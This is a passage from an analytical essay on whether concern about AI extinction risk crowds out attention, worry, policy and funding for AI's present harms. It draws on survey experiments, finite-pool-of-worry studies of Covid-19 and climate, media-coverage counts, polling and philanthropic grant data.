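The claim needs evidence at several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. This version is true only if talk of extinction caused the investment and the investment reduced work on present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid progress that followed made people worry about extinction.

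### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

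Participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study used all three measures. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3.

If those headlines were also a distraction, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes, with P values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses (below 0.05 is the usual standard for statistical significance):

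| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance. Study 3 had more participants and didn't reproduce the fall. Study 3's margin of error roughly rules out a fall of more than 0.2 points, and a simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15. A small distraction effect on this measure is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

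The experiments are much weaker evidence about editors, legislators and budgets. Participants read a few headlines in one sitting, so the results can't show what years of coverage would do. Participants could also give every risk a ten, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story inside. Because the control group read nothing, comparing the two groups doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about a biased hiring system.

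Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether worry about extinction reduces worry about present harms. As a commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* pointed out, worry about present harms might still reduce worry about extinction.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes summarises the findings more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

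### Is worry limited, or only attention?

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one fear grows, others shrink. Research after the 2008 recession seemed to support this, because concern about climate change fell as people worried more about the economy. Covid-19 provided a better test, since it gave people an enormous new worry within weeks.

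Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people took climate change about as seriously as before. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

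The subjects people talked about changed far more. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064% between March and August 2020, a fall of 56%. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, so if they had displaced all other subjects equally, climate change would have lost about 1.5% of its tweets. Many people used other words for the pandemic, so its true share was higher, but probably not by enough to explain the fall. It seems more likely that people who had been discussing climate change switched to the pandemic, and that lockdowns stopped the marches they had been posting about.

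Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, also found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023) that as attention to Covid-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it didn't. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

An early version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), used 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When Covid-19 got more attention, climate change and terrorism got less, but the economy and unemployment got more. If attention to AI works the same way, news about extinction from AI could draw attention away from climate change and towards AI's present harms, such as biased hiring software. The second effect may not carry over, though, because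 the pandemic caused unemployment, whereas extinction and biased hiring software are related only in that both involve AI.

Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that Americans shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as Covid-19 spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

The evidence on worry is less consistent. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* also interprets Twitter data as support for Weber's original hypothesis. But people can stay worried about something while posting about something else, so surveys seem a better measure.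 *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, which calls the evidence mixed, cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

Paying less attention to a danger is sometimes reasonable. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes an alternative explanation called rational prioritisation, in which people deliberately set aside a slow danger while they deal with an urgent one. This is sensible as long as they return to the slow danger later.

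Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, and the pandemic reduced worry much less than it reduced attention. Their result is therefore about what one would expect even if news about extinction were taking a lot of attention from other subjects.

### Why attention doesn't follow expected impact

Attention would probably not match expected impact even if subjects never competed for it, because people respond only weakly to the size of a problem and sometimes only weakly to its probability.

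In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. People who were told that 2,000 birds died each year offered $80 on average. Those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. One explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and offer an amount based on how the picture makes them feel.

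Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have done something similar. They rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, although an existential risk could kill everybody. (A scale that stops at ten leaves little room to rate extinction any higher.)

In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of an electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 and $10. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and thinks it happens mainly when an outcome provokes strong emotions. A frightening technology could therefore get a lot of attention when it has a 1% chance of causing disaster, and only slightly more when the chance rises to 50%.

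The prospect of extinction from AI doesn't seem to motivate people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised them most and those about existential risk least. If this is typical, campaigns about extinction are unlikely to draw attention away from campaigns about jobs.

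Attention also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to how serious a problem is. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
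5. The problem enters what Downs, in a passage quoted by Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs relied on his impressions of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or closed a federal organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity clearly peaked in one decade, either while public concern was highest or soon afterwards. For the environment, two-thirds of the activity came in the 1970s and early 1980s.

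In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. The figure is rough because their data cover only seven years of the 1930s but more than twelve for the period they call the 1970s. Still, it makes sense that a new agency would keep its staff and budget after the public had lost interest. A few years of alarm about AI could therefore affect policy for decades. A problem that gets no attention in those years may miss its chance to get its own agency, which would be a more lasting loss than a few months out of the news.

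### Where attention went in 2025 and 2026

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that contained at least one term for AI and one for risk. Their share of the paper rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. This overstates how much of the paper is about AI risk, because an article about a bank's results would count if it mentioned both in passing. Such an article might have appeared without AI, so the increase doesn't mean that the paper dropped 7% of its other stories.

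Shen also sorted the recurring subjects into seven kinds of risk. Four had enough coverage to follow from day to day: privacy and security, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and social, economic and environmental harm. The category for failures of AI systems themselves, which is closest to the usual worries about extinction, did not. The sorting is approximate because it relied on an automatic comparison of texts, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that worries about extinction have crowded present harms out of the news.

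The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides reports of harm from AI into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking one. When total coverage is growing, a theme's share can fall even as the number of stories about it rises. If coverage of AI harms tripled and privacy's share halved, the number of stories about privacy would still rise by 50%.

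Americans are worried about AI, but it isn't their top concern. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious. Among workers, 27% worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

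*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters ranked the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran highest before the November 2026 elections. Economic problems also came first in a Pew survey of 5,103 adults that April (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). AI hasn't displaced the subjects that usually decide elections, but it could have displaced concerns that rarely come near the top of such lists, such as preparing for pandemics.

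Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 131 AI-related laws passed by American states in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. Some of the 2024 laws set new limits on deepfakes in elections, a present harm.

### Support and competition

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that learning a new reason to fear something rarely makes the old reasons seem less serious, and that most measures against one kind of AI risk either help with the others or do them no harm. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society only slowly, once believed the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

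Public concern about AI mostly does not displace concern about other problems. Concern can also lead people to support spending. *Credible Threat* found in 2020 that people who saw Covid-19 or climate change as a greater threat were more willing to have the government pay for research on it. Someone who worries about both may want more money for both, but a finance ministry has to decide how much each gets.

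Even the post that argues for mutual support acknowledges that people have to choose when resources are limited. Some agendas can expand more easily than others. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. A few days later, Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Three of its four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with harm to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international meetings were better suited to present harms. That may be true, but a two-day summit can't add topics as easily as an executive order can. Readers' attention is also limited, and the many who already feel worn out by the news are unlikely to read more of it to make room for AI.

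Legislators would still have to choose between some aims however much time they spent on AI. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the public release of AI models, which might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread but could also make AI less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition.

Expert labour is harder to share than agenda time. A researcher who spends a year testing whether AI systems deceive their users can't spend the same year checking hospital software for bias. Some work serves both purposes, and Richards and colleagues themselves say that learning to detect manipulation by AI would help in the short term. The loss to other causes depends on where the few thousand people who work on AI risk came from. A specialist who leaves pandemic research for AI can't easily be replaced in such a small field, while a programmer who leaves an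 advertising company takes nothing from other good causes. A survey of what these people did before, and what they would otherwise be doing now, would be better evidence of displacement than another survey of public concern.

Within a fixed budget, spending more on AI leaves less for other causes, but budgets can grow. AI's share of Coefficient Giving's grants rose from about a quarter to about a third in 2025, yet its other causes still got roughly $700 million, up from $500 million, because total giving grew. If AI's share had stayed at a quarter, they would have got nearly $90 million more.

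Groups concerned with present harms also continued to attract funding after the risk of extinction from AI became a public issue. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so foundations may have made some of these decisions before the debate about extinction became prominent, but these groups did not suddenly lose funding.

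Spending on AI safety is still far too small to take much from the largest causes. Even if $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2026 came entirely from climate finance, which totals roughly $1.6 trillion a year, climate finance would fall by only 0.06%. The hundreds of billions of dollars that investors have put into AI companies are much more likely to have displaced other spending, and most of that money has little to do with concern about risk. If spending on AI safety rose to the 15.8% of GDP a year in Jones's baseline, it would compete with almost everything a government buys.

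Losing a given amount of funding to AI would hurt a smaller field more. The world probably spends less than $10 billion a year on preventing the worst pandemics, so moving $1 billion of that to AI would cut it by more than a tenth.
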